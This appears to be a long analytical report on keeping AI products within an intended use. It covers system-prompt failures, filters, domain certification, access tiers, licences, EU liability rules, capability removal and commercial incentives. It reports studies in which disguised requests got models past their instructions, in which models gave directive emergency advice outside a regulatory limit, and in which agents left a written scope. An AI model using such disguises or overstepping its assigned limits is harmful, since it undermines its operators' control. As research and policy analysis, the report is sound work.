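Lei and colleagues give average failure rates of about 12 per cent on plain out-of-domain requests and 71 per cent on disguised ones, but their detailed results are worse. The 12 per cent is the average for three large models, which failed on 83 per cent of the disguised requests. The 12 models in their main comparison, two from each of six families, failed on average on about 30 per cent of plain requests and 74 per cent of disguised ones.

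The best closed models did far better. All of these models are now old, so a maker who starts today could probably expect better results. But the smaller models that a company might choose to save money were much less reliable. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused only 8 per cent of the plain out-of-domain requests. Lei and colleagues also got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer requests outside their assigned roles by disguising the requests further.

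An exam question put to a bank's assistant is harmless and obviously off-topic. Lei and colleagues argue that a model that can't refuse even such questions can't be trusted with harder rules. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because developers train models to be more careful with dangerous requests than with trivia. On the other hand, a real patient's out-of-domain requests will often be much closer to the permitted ones. She is more likely to ask a diabetes app about her blood-pressure tablets than about astronomy.

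One failure also made others more likely. As a human-resources helper, Llama-3.3 70B refused 69 per cent of disguised requests at the start of a conversation. Once it had answered one, it refused only 3 per cent of further ones, and its refusal rate for plain requests fell from 99.6 to 53 per cent. A maker who tests each question in a fresh conversation could therefore greatly overestimate how reliably the model follows its instructions with a patient who has been chatting for weeks.

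Lei and colleagues found a simple partial remedy: adding a reminder of the system prompt after each user's message. This raised Llama-3.3 70B's score from 54 to 95, but it cut the share of permitted requests that Gemma-3 27B accepted from 74 to 37 per cent. The maker would need to repeat the tests for each model it uses, including the tests of whether patients still get the help they are entitled to.

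### Medical limits and combined rules

Weissman and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 and Llama-3 would stay within a regulatory boundary. They told the models to act as decision support in a doctor's office and explained that the FDA had not authorised them as a medical device, so they had to avoid specific directives, especially in emergencies. Both models complied in their final answers about preventive care. When asked about emergencies such as cardiac arrest, sepsis and stroke, GPT-4 gave device-like advice every time and Llama-3 did so 52 per cent of the time. Each model gave 25 answers, five for each of five emergencies.

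A longer prompt with 48 examples from the FDA's own guidance made no difference to these overall rates.

All of the advice was clinically appropriate. Some of it, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, was suitable only for trained staff, but some would have helped a bystander, such as advice to call an ambulance or give naloxone for an opioid overdose. A model that followed its instructions strictly might have withheld that help. The experiment therefore shows both that the models exceeded their instructed limits and that those limits were poorly suited to emergencies.

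Those were 2024 models, and nobody seems to have published a retest on 2026 models. A retest would also need new instructions, because the FDA revised the guidance in January 2026.

*Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study of how models follow an organisation's rules in general. It invented 30 companies with 882 rules between them and gave each company's rules to a chatbot. The five models tested on questions involving only one rule made errors in 2.4 to 4.2 per cent of cases. When questions involved several rules at once, the error rate across nine models was 33.1 per cent, ranging from 15.9 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 49.3 per cent for the worst model.

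In one of their examples, a customer with diabetes asks about lunch options. The company allows its chatbot to describe products but forbids personal medical advice, so it should answer part of the question and leave out the rest. Models often did one of these correctly but not the other. They had even more trouble with rules that required them to ask for something before answering. Question length doesn't seem to explain the errors, since the models did about as badly on the shortest quarter of these questions as on the longest.

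Liu and colleagues chose combinations of rules that were likely to cause trouble, and a language model judged the answers, so 33 per cent is not an estimate for everyday use. But combinations are common in practice. Of 1,000 labelled cases from deployed chatbots, 47.6 per cent involved more than one rule, and the chatbots got those cases wrong about three times as often as the others. Liu and colleagues also asked three city governments' chatbots 30 questions each and judged 44 of the 90 answers incorrect.

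This makes instructions harder to assure than they look. The invented companies have about 29 rules each, which a maker could test one at a time, but those rules form 406 pairs, and the maker has to work out which pairs will ever come up in the same request. Instructions are even harder to rely on when they get in the way of an agent's goal. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) found that eight models stayed within a written scope in 34 to 87 per cent of such runs.

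### Filters around the model

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that reads the user's request, the main model's answer or both, and blocks whatever falls outside the intended use. The maker can test and update it without changing the main model. A user who gets the main model to violate its instructions still has to get the answer past the filter.

Filters add delay and computing costs, and they block some legitimate requests. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, cites a wrongful refusal rate of about 0.5 per cent for Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters for dangerous content. Even at that rate, wrongful refusals can make up a large share of blocked requests, because legitimate requests usually far outnumber the others. Suppose that 1 per cent of 100,000 requests to the diabetes app are out of domain, and that a filter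 catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the rest. It would stop 950 out-of-domain requests, miss 50, and block 495 legitimate ones, so about a third of the blocked requests would be legitimate.

Wybitul also points out that providers sometimes use a less capable model as the filter to keep delays short, and attackers can exploit the difference in ability.

A maker would normally use instructions and a filter together. If the instructions fail on 12 per cent of out-of-domain requests and the filter misses 5 per cent, 0.6 per cent get through, provided that the two fail independently. They may well not, because a disguise that gets a request past the instructions could also get it past the filter. If the filter misses half of the requests that get past the instructions, 6 per cent get through. The maker therefore has to test the two together rather than multiply their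 failure rates.

The larger problem for assurance is that such tests cover only the attacks someone has already thought of. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, note that attackers have got around many safeguards shortly after release. A safety case also has to cover future users, so Emde and colleagues looked for a filter whose limits they could prove.

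### A filter with a guarantee

Their guarantee, called domain certification, limits how likely a model is to give a forbidden answer, whatever the user types. Write $L(y \mid x)$ for the probability that model $L$ gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, and let $F$ be the set of forbidden answers. The model is certified at the level $\epsilon$ if

$$L(y \mid x) \leq \epsilon \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every } y \text{ in } F$$

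An ordinary language model has no useful guarantee of this kind, because some strange string of characters might make it give almost any answer. Emde and colleagues provide one with an algorithm called VALID, which uses a second, much smaller "guide" model, $G$. They train the guide only on text from the permitted domain, so it finds medical sentences likely, for example, and sentences about geography very unlikely. The guide never sees the user's prompt. VALID then works as follows:

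1. The general model proposes an answer $y$, which is $N_y$ tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).
2. VALID compares the probability that the general model gave this answer with the probability that the guide gives it.
3. It releases the answer if $\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \leq kN_y$, where $k$ is a threshold that the maker sets.
4. Otherwise it discards the answer and asks the general model for another, up to $T$ times. If every attempt fails, the user gets no answer.

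The guarantee follows from the third step. On any one attempt, the general model proposes $y$ with probability $L(y \mid x)$, and VALID releases it only if that probability is at most $2^{kN_y}G(y)$. With $T$ attempts, the chance of releasing $y$ can be at most $T$ times as high. If $M$ is the whole system, then

$$M(y \mid x) \leq 2^{kN_y} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$$

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no wording of the request can raise the limit.

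For an answer of 50 tokens, with $k = 2$ and a single attempt, the factor $2^{kN_y}$ multiplies the guide's probability by 4 for each token. If the guide gives each token of an answer about geography a probability of 0.1, the limit is $0.4^{50}$, or about 1 in $10^{20}$. If it gives each token of a medical answer a probability of 0.3, the limit is $1.2^{50}$, which is more than 1 and so doesn't restrict the answer.

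Emde and colleagues tried this on medical questions. The general model, Llama-3 8B, had about 8 billion parameters, and the guide had 184 million. They trained the guide on about 200,000 medical questions and answers, and used answers to non-medical questions as the forbidden set. They then tested the system on PubMedQA, a test of medical question answering, at different levels of certification. They counted a question as correct only if the general model got it right and VALID would also have released the correct full answer.

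Emde and colleagues also give an example of the level a real service might need. A service that handles 10 requests a second gets about 315 million a year. If its operator can tolerate a forbidden answer once a year, they suggest certifying at about 10<sup>-9</sup>. The last column below applies the PubMedQA results to a service of that size, in the worst case where every request is a perfect attack aimed at the same forbidden answer:

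| Limit for each forbidden answer | PubMedQA score | Correct answers that VALID blocks | How often one forbidden answer could appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | None | No guarantee |
| 10<sup>-5</sup> | 66.7% | 9% | About 3,150 times a year |
| 10<sup>-10</sup> | 47.7% | 35% | Once in about 32 years |

The looser certificate lowers the score only slightly, but it is 10,000 times too weak for the service in the example. With a certificate at 10<sup>-9</sup>, the score would be between 47.7 and 66.7 per cent, probably towards the lower end. The score falls because the system refuses more questions, so it becomes less useful but doesn't give more wrong advice. Refusing roughly a third of the questions the model could have answered would still be a heavy loss for a medical reference tool.

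VALID's other drawbacks are modest. The maker has to train the guide and run it on every answer, but the guide is small, and extra attempts add computation only when VALID rejects the first answer. Emde and colleagues found that allowing more attempts let through many more legitimate answers while weakening the guarantee only slightly.

### What the guarantee covers

The limit applies to each forbidden answer separately, and there are many ways to word the same forbidden advice. Suppose the system could word advice on divorce in a million ways, each with a probability of at most 10<sup>-9</sup>. The probability of getting one of them could be as high as 1 in 1,000, or about 315,000 answers a year for the service in the example. With a billion wordings, the limits add up to 1, so they would allow every answer to be advice on divorce.

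The real total may be far lower, but nobody can add it up. Emde and colleagues say the forbidden set is too large and too hard to describe precisely. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about harmful answers in general, because the number of possible outputs is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the output's length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible outputs of 20 tokens. The paper therefore looks for upper and lower limits on the total. Its new method steers the model towards harmful answers to raise the lower limit, which ordinary sampling usually leaves at zero. This could help a reviewer reject a bad product, but she would need a low upper limit to approve a good one.

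Emde and colleagues also have to check the certificate on a finite list of forbidden answers. The formula gives a limit for any given answer, but an answer missing from the list may have a looser limit than every answer on it. In their medical test, the list came from general-knowledge questions on subjects such as geography, whereas the diabetes app needs a boundary within medicine. A guide trained on medical text would assign quite a high probability to a sentence about a rash. The maker would therefore have to train a guide on diabetes text alone and test it on answers about other illnesses, which are much harder to separate from text about diabetes.

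The guide doesn't receive the prompt, so it can't detect when a permitted answer responds to a forbidden question. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often to file a return. The same answer would pass if the user asked how often to shower. They suggest training the general model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, so that the guide can detect when that subject is forbidden.

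A small guide also cannot reliably distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning, and it would probably rate "take 24 units" and "take 42 units" as equally normal. VALID can support a claim about which subjects a system discusses, but the maker needs separate evidence that what the system says is correct.

Emde and colleagues considered using only a narrow model like the guide. It would have been very hard to lead off topic, but it answered medical questions much worse than the general model did.

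### Checking who is asking

A filter that reads only text can't verify who is typing. Wybitul gives the example of a question about which parts of a virus human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous might ask it in the same words, and the filter couldn't then block the attacker without also blocking the researcher. Users can also invent a respectable reason for asking, which the filter can't check.

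Wybitul proposes that providers ask for proof of identity or qualifications before releasing sensitive material. Experts would sort the material into categories by risk. Basic knowledge would stay open to everyone, the middle category would require an identity check, and the highest-risk category would require something like a biosafety certificate. If a user lacked the credentials for restricted material, the system would refuse and explain which check they had to complete. In borderline cases, it could answer but keep a more detailed log.

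He estimates that an identity check would cost less than $2 per user, paid once. Few users would notice it. Even restricting every question about pathogens, which is far more than he recommends, would affect an estimated 0.85 per cent of queries. Where the provider would otherwise refuse everyone, the check can only increase access. It could also stop attackers who split a dangerous request into innocent-looking parts, because they would need the credentials for each part.

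The proposal was untested, and Wybitul acknowledges several difficulties. Filters would still have to sort answers into categories, and would make mistakes. Researchers in countries that don't issue the right certificates could lose access. The provider would also hold records linking real names to sensitive questions, which could be leaked or used for surveillance.

The leading developers now use tiered release for dangerous abilities. OpenAI has released the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra in tiers, while Anthropic offers one model under two names, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, with different safeguards. Tiers are useful in cybersecurity because the people who defend a hospital's network need to find the same weaknesses as the people who attack it.

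A developer that built two products on one model would need a separate argument about control for each. For the more restricted product, it would have to show that the safeguards hold against anyone who signs up. For the less restricted one, it would have to show that only suitable people get access and that they don't lend out their accounts. If 10,000 organisations have access and one in 1,000 leaks its login details, outsiders can use ten accounts. There is little public evidence yet on how often such leaks happen.

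A provider that runs the model on its own servers can at least close those accounts, but Meta could not do this once LLaMA's weights had leaked.

The strictest form of tiering would give each group of users a separate model that lacks the knowledge that group isn't meant to have. Wybitul considers this robust but impractical, because a provider might have to maintain dozens of versions. The next section covers how far developers can remove abilities from a model.

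Access control is less effective at restricting a product to one purpose. A pharmacist who has proved she is one can still ask a medical chatbot to draft her lease. UpDoc is available only on prescription, but the prescription doesn't limit what the patient asks it. The maker still depends on instructions and filters to keep the app to its intended use.

### Terms of use and licences

An acceptable use policy costs almost nothing to write. The provider might rule out medical diagnoses or political campaigning and reserve the right to close accounts. Enforcing the policy is expensive, since someone has to look for violations, investigate them and deal with appeals.

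Such terms don't seem to change much without enforcement. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* observes that the public increasingly uses general-purpose language models for decisions about health, even though the models come with statements that they are not for clinical decisions. In *AI in Medicine*, a commentary published by a Harvard health law centre, Martin and Peile (2026) similarly argue that ChatGPT Health has no real safeguards against large-scale use for other purposes, and they want the FDA to step in. Their commentary is a legal opinion and doesn't measure how people use the product.

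Providers sometimes enforce their terms. In January 2024, OpenAI suspended a developer that had used its technology to build a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president. OpenAI's policy forbade political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent. The suspension worked quickly because the chatbot depended on OpenAI's servers, but it came after the Washington Post had reported on the group behind the bot. A regulator shouldn't assume a provider will find every such case on its own.

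When a model's weights are open, the provider cannot close a user's account to cut off access, and the user can leave out the system prompt and the filter. The provider can then restrict use only through the licence. The 2022 licence for BLOOM, an open language model from the BigScience research project, forbids using the model to give medical advice and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the same restrictions in their own terms. On paper, the restrictions therefore apply to each later user, but the project has no technical means of enforcing them.

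Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids military use. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it couldn't take the model back.

Licences still influence organisations that have something to lose. A hospital's lawyers will read the terms before it adopts a model, and its insurer may refuse to cover a use the terms forbid. Written terms therefore work best on careful customers. They help prevent accidental overreach but do little against deliberate misuse, which is consistent with William Fry's doubt about whether contract terms alone would satisfy the EU's ban on abusive imagery.

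### Who answers for a changed purpose

If a customer uses a product for something its provider excluded, the law has to decide who must prove that the new use is safe. The EU's AI Act deals with this in Article 25. In the text adopted in 2024, a customer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of these cases:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
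- it substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk;
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Suppose a lettings agency buys the lease summariser and sets it up to rank job applicants. Recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so the agency would replace the software company as the provider of that system. It would then have to manage the system's risks, write technical documentation, arrange human oversight and show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

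The agency could hardly do this alone, since it knows almost nothing about how the company built the software. Article 25 therefore requires the original provider to cooperate with the new one, supply the necessary information and give reasonable technical access. But the original provider doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A clear use limit protects the company, but the agency still has the full burden of proof, with much less of the evidence.

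If the company hasn't set a clear limit, ranking job applicants could count as part of the system's intended purpose under the Commission's draft guidelines, which would make the company responsible from the start. Both rules give providers a good reason to state narrow purposes, but neither requires them to build a filter to keep customers within those purposes.

A company that deliberately adapts a general model for medicine faces a related problem under the EU's separate law on medical devices. It has to define, estimate and reduce the device's risks, then monitor those that remain. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the general abilities of these adapted models conflict with this established approach.

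Nobody knows how well Article 25 will work, because the duties for recruitment and other listed uses don't apply yet. It resembles the liability American doctors take on when they prescribe off-label, but a lettings agency probably lacks a doctor's training to judge the risk. A large employer with its own lawyers may decide that ranking applicants this way isn't worth the trouble, while a small agency may not know about the rule.

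## Whether a narrow model can be good enough

A diabetes app built on a narrow model would have less need for filters, but the model would also have to do its job well. Emde and colleagues' small medical "guide" model answered medical questions much worse than the general model it was checking. The general model was more than 40 times larger, so size may explain the gap as much as narrow training does.

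### Training on one subject from the start

Leitão Filho and colleagues, who built the shaft-analysis model, argue that a model of a given size should do better in its own domain if it doesn't use capacity on thousands of other subjects. They cite GraphCast, a specialised AI model that outperformed traditional numerical weather forecasting, but GraphCast was being compared with physical simulations, not general AI models. They also acknowledge that the formal version of their claim relies on simplifying assumptions, including that domains are independent.

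Domains may well depend on one another, because a model may need simple skills from a wide range of data before it can learn a harder one. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested this idea with an artificial puzzle in *On the creation of narrow AI*. They gave small neural networks strings of 68 zeros and ones. The first four digits were switches, and each switch controlled four of the other 64, at fixed positions that the network had to learn. If only one switch was on, the network had to determine whether the four digits it controlled contained an odd or even number of ones. If all four switches were on, the network had to do the same for all 16 controlled digits together.

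Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the 16-digit task. Of these, 27 learned the 16-digit task within 2 billion examples, most of them within 200 million. They also trained 40 networks on the 16-digit task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples.

The likely reason is that the simple tasks split the search into smaller ones. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, and a network that has found 15 of the right ones still does no better than chance. There are only 635,376 ways to choose four. Once a network has learned the four small groups, it only has to combine four answers. Networks with two hidden layers also did better than networks with one, only 19 of which learned the 16-digit task. This fits the explanation, because the first layer can work out the groups and the second can combine them.

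Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks show such a strong effect. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. Proteins and weather seem similar, because the input has a fixed form and the model doesn't have to interpret what a person means. But a patient using the diabetes app may say, "I've been off my food since the wedding", and a model trained only on text about insulin might not recognise this as a symptom.

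### Cutting a general model down

A developer could instead train a model broadly and then remove what the product doesn't need. One method is pruning, which deletes the parts of a network that contribute least to the wanted task. Pruning works cleanly only if different skills use different parts of the network.

Michaud and colleagues trained puzzle-solving networks on two separate families of tasks, then deleted as many neurons as they could while keeping one family's combined skill. With a little retraining, they could often still recover some of the unwanted skill. How entangled the two skills were depended on the random starting point of training. When they trained the network further on the wanted task before pruning, with a penalty that pushed unneeded connections towards zero, they could prune more heavily and the unwanted skill didn't come back.

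They also pruned Llama-3.2 1B, a small general language model, to specialise it in Python code, then briefly retrained it on Python to recover the lost performance. For a given model size and amount of data, this worked better than training a new model from scratch. It also beat distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The comparison is tentative, because the researchers didn't tune each method for the best result, but it suggests that a developer who wants a good small model should start from a general one.

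Assurance also requires evidence that the other abilities are gone, and the experiment provides little because Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned models only on Python. They also found that deleting neurons at random, followed by the same retraining, worked about as well as choosing the neurons carefully. That counts against the idea that the model has a set of "Python neurons" that a developer could keep while discarding the rest.

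Machine unlearning keeps the whole network but adjusts its parameters so that it can no longer use particular knowledge. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider it most promising for removing specific data, such as one person's records after a deletion request. They are much more doubtful about removing an ability, because a model may rebuild it from harmless knowledge. For example, a model that has unlearned one way to make a dangerous chemical may work out another from the general chemistry it retains.

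The maker of the diabetes app would have the same difficulty with advice on blood-pressure tablets. If the model retained information about kidneys, drug interactions and how doctors set doses, it could probably still produce such advice, perhaps with more mistakes. Barez and colleagues add that unlearning can interfere with other safety measures and has side effects that are hard to predict. The maker would therefore have to retest the model on the intended task after each round of unlearning.

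### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

An ability removed by unlearning usually returns quickly with further training, but a model takes much longer to learn one it never had. Several groups have therefore tried removing a subject from the training data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained two or more keywords, about 8 per cent of the main training set. A looser version used a classifier to keep some of these documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of performance on unrelated subjects. Their tests were mostly multiple-choice questions, and the models hadn't been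 trained to follow instructions and were weaker than other open models of their size.

Even showing that a model was ignorant took some care. The standard test has four options per question, so guessing should score 25 per cent, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent. They therefore kept only the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone.

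The filtered models also did well when the prompt included a passage that contained the answer, because removing knowledge doesn't remove the ability to read. If a developer left dermatology out of the diabetes model and a patient pasted in a web page about rashes, the model could probably still use the page to advise her. The developer would still need to control what reaches the model, especially if the app can search the web.

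In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from their models' training data. They filtered individual words and phrases as well as whole documents, because a page about farming may contain one sentence on food poisoning. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. These models lost a little ability in biology and none that the researchers could detect in other subjects. A model trained on unfiltered data needed only 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the most strictly filtered model. When Rathi and Radford removed whole documents instead, the unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the computing power to match the filtered one.

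The filtered models still answered medical questions. Some of their answers were gibberish, but others were fluent and wrong, such as the claim that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer. Rathi and Radford then trained the models to refuse health questions. The most strictly filtered model refused about twice as many as an ordinary model with the same refusal training, without refusing noticeably more questions on other topics.

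That is encouraging for a company that wants no medicine in its product, such as the maker of the lease summariser. It is less useful for the diabetes app, whose intended use includes some of medicine and excludes the rest. The filtered models could tell medical text from other text, but they had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering doesn't give fine control over individual subjects within the removed area.

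### Putting an ability where it can be removed

Filters depend on labels, and labels are often wrong. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* was set to catch 98 per cent of the hazardous biology, more than half of what it flagged was harmless. They propose training on all the data while steering what the model learns about one subject into a small part of the network, which the developer can then delete.

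The researchers tried this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They reserved a small set of components in each layer for biology, and only those components could change when the model trained on an article labeled as biology. For some of the other articles, they switched those components off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved components to zero.

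This method works better than filtering when labels are missing. In another test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on stories in English and Spanish, while leaving 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved components had begun to specialise in Spanish, they absorbed most of the unlabelled Spanish too.

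In the Wikipedia test, the model needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computing power to reach the same level of general knowledge. It also became somewhat worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which overlap with biology.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its model has a large core that is always on and a small module for each special subject. The main experiment used modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch each module on or off after training, which gives 16 combinations from one training run. Training a separate filtered model for five of these combinations would cost five times as much. Switching a module off left the model about as weak in that subject as a model trained without any text on it, and about as capable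 in general.

Roland and colleagues measure how badly a model performs by how far through its training an ordinary model would be when it reached the same performance. In a test on children's stories, their model had modules for four special topics, and they left only one switched on. On stories about deadlines, one of the three topics that were off, it matched an ordinary model that was 61 per cent of the way through its training. A model that can write stories at all can predict much of a story about a deadline, so this result is stronger than it sounds. The gap grew as models got larger, up to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and they didn't test professional tasks.

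Assessors might like this design because they can check whether a module is on, whereas they have to attack a filter to learn how well it works. Work on this design continues. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) is about moving hazardous knowledge into removable "experts" in mixture-of-experts models, which divide their work among many sub-networks.

### Specialised and general models on medical text

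A model sold for medicine or law usually isn't narrow in the sense that matters for assurance. Michaud and colleagues observe that the most competent AI system in any domain today tends to be a general one, and that developers typically make domain-specific models by fine-tuning a general model, or training it further on specialist material. Fine-tuning may improve a model's medical answers, but it isn't designed to remove its ability to answer questions about leases. A maker who buys such a model for the diabetes app therefore faces the same hazards as before.

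A comparison by Rathi and Radford seems at first to favour specialist models. To filter their data, they needed to mark the medical words in each document. They tested ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters, against a pair of small models they had trained themselves, with 122 million parameters in total. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the general model scored 0.81 and the pair scored 0.88. Rathi and Radford conclude that small, task-specific models beat large, general ones at this task.

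But the small models weren't narrow either, since they had learned from a broad collection of educational web pages. When Rathi and Radford replaced half of that text with medical papers, the score rose only from 0.830 to 0.834 on one set of documents and fell only from 0.880 to 0.877 on another. Concentrating on medicine therefore contributed very little to the advantage over ModernBERT-large, most of which came from the models' design and better general text.

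Marking medical words is also much easier than advising a patient. Together with the poor answers from Emde and colleagues' guide model, the result suggests that small models can sort text well but struggle to answer questions about it. Neither experiment compares a language model trained only on medicine with a general model of the same size and design on clinical work, so neither can show how much the narrowness itself reduces performance.

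How good a narrow model has to be also depends on how much of the job it does. If fixed logic calculates the insulin dose and ordinary software chooses the replies, the model only has to identify glucose readings, doses taken and symptoms in what a patient says. That requires little medical knowledge, so a small model might well be good enough. But it still needs a broad grasp of everyday speech, because patients may also mention things like a wedding.

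### Removing one subject or keeping only one

The filtering and module experiments all removed one subject, or a few, and kept everything else. Roland and colleagues build this into their definitions, which include the general core in every version of the model. Their work is a response to misuse, where the developer can name the dangerous subject in advance. A maker who wants to prove only that a diabetes app is safe has the opposite problem:

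| | Remove one dangerous subject | Keep only one wanted subject |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A general assistant that knows no virology | A diabetes assistant that knows nothing else |
| What the developer has to identify | Text about virology | Text about diabetes, and the general language the job requires |
| What tests have to show | Failure on virology questions | Failure on questions about everything else |
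| Hazards the maker still has to assess | Those of every other subject | Those of diabetes and of questions close to it |

Success in the left-hand column doesn't imply success in the right-hand one. One obstacle to keeping only a single subject is that it leaves little text for training. Biology made up 3.7 per cent of the 3.7 billion tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, or about 137 million. Roland and colleagues trained their 800-million-parameter models on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the biology articles would be enough for a model with about 7 million parameters, whereas the one Shilov and colleagues trained had 254 million. A developer could find more biology text elsewhere or use the same text repeatedly, but there is far less text about diabetes than about biology as a whole.

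Roland and colleagues also tried an older design called DEMix, which gives each subject its own module but has no shared core. It did poorly when some subjects had much less text than others. They explain that each module had to learn basic language separately from its own subject's limited text.

A developer could try to approximate a single-subject model by removing many subjects. In the experiment on children's stories, Roland and colleagues increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20, and the method still worked. For the diabetes app, divorce law would probably be easy to remove, but removing it would do little for patients' safety. The most useful subjects to remove would be other branches of medicine, because patients will ask about them and a wrong answer could hurt someone. Those are also the hardest to separate from diabetes. Roland and colleagues warn that when wanted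 and unwanted abilities overlap substantially, there may be no method that can separate them cleanly.

The maker would then have to show that the abilities were gone. If a model was trained from scratch on one subject, an assessor can inspect the training data. If all 60,000 examples concern transmission shafts, she has little need to test the model on tenancy law. A model cut down from a general one has learned from text on almost every subject, so she would have to test it on one subject after another, and the list would never end. The experiments so far suggest that for work involving language, cutting down a general model gives better performance for the money, but it leaves the maker with weaker evidence that the model can do nothing else.

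## Whether use limits survive commercial pressure

A maker that blocks out-of-domain requests, or cuts its model down to one subject, turns customers away. The diabetes company could sell to more people if its app also discussed blood pressure, rashes and diets, and a general model can already do that at almost no extra engineering cost. Getting those uses approved is expensive, though, because each needs its own evidence. The maker therefore earns most by claiming a single use while selling to people who also want the app for other things.

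### What an extra use is worth

An AI maker has more to weigh than the drug companies did when they promoted unapproved uses, because it may also have an approval to lose. Let $m$ be its yearly profit from use outside the claim, $q$ the yearly probability that a court or regulator acts, $P$ the penalty, and $V$ the value of the approval and any other business that would go with it. Tolerating the extra use pays, on average, if

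$$m > q(P + V)$$

The maker can also block the extra use, or prove that it is safe and sell it openly. Suppose that the extra use brings in $5 million a year, proof would cost $2 million a year, the penalty is $20 million and the chance of action is 5 per cent. The figures are invented:

| What the maker does | Yearly gain with no approval to lose | Yearly gain with an approval worth $60 million |
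|---|---|---|
| Blocks the extra use | $0 | $0 |
| Tolerates it | $4 million | $1 million |
| Proves it safe | $3 million | $3 million |

The maker with an approval does best by proving the new use, while the maker without one does best by tolerating it. If the new use could not be proved at a reasonable price, even the approved maker would tolerate it until the chance of action exceeded 6.25 per cent a year. The threshold for the other maker is 25 per cent.

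So a company that has never sought approval has less reason to police its users than one that has. Harm to users affects the calculation only through $P$ and $V$, and harm that nobody traces to the product doesn't affect it at all.

### Tesla's written limit

Tesla's Autopilot is a "Level 2" system, which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. The manual said its steering function was for controlled-access highways, which have no junctions or crossings. In 2016, a driver in Florida was using Autopilot on a road with junctions when a lorry turned across his path, and the crash killed him.

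The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't make rules. In 2017, after a Florida driver using Tesla's Autopilot died in a crash, it recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers build in safeguards to confine driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla kept letting drivers use Autopilot outside those conditions. In 2019, another Florida driver died in a very similar crash, and the board listed Tesla's failure to limit the system's use among the causes.

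The road safety regulator, which can order recalls, took longer to act. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. The remedy, a software update, added more prominent warnings, extra checks when drivers used the steering function away from controlled-access highways, and suspension of the function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The function still worked on other roads. Tesla could have blocked it there, since the cars could evidently identify those roads in order to apply the extra checks. In April 2024, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because some updated cars had crashed.

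Liability has started to cost more. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in Key Largo and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator while reaching for his phone. Spread over the recalled cars, the award comes to about $120 per car. That is small compared with the thousands of dollars Tesla has charged for its more advanced driving software, but a series of such verdicts would make the cost significant.

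In January 2026, Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States and Canada. It now promotes Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is also Level 2 but is meant for city streets too. The newer system's stated conditions therefore include many roads that Autopilot's excluded.

### Mercedes' technical limit

Mercedes-Benz sold the closest product to the motorway car. In December 2021, its Drive Pilot became the first system to meet the UN's rule on automated lane keeping, as ANSA's *Mercedes* (2021) reports. Drive Pilot was Level 3, so the driver could shop or send emails until the car signalled her to take over. At Level 3, responsibility for the driving passes from the driver to the technology, according to auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr*.

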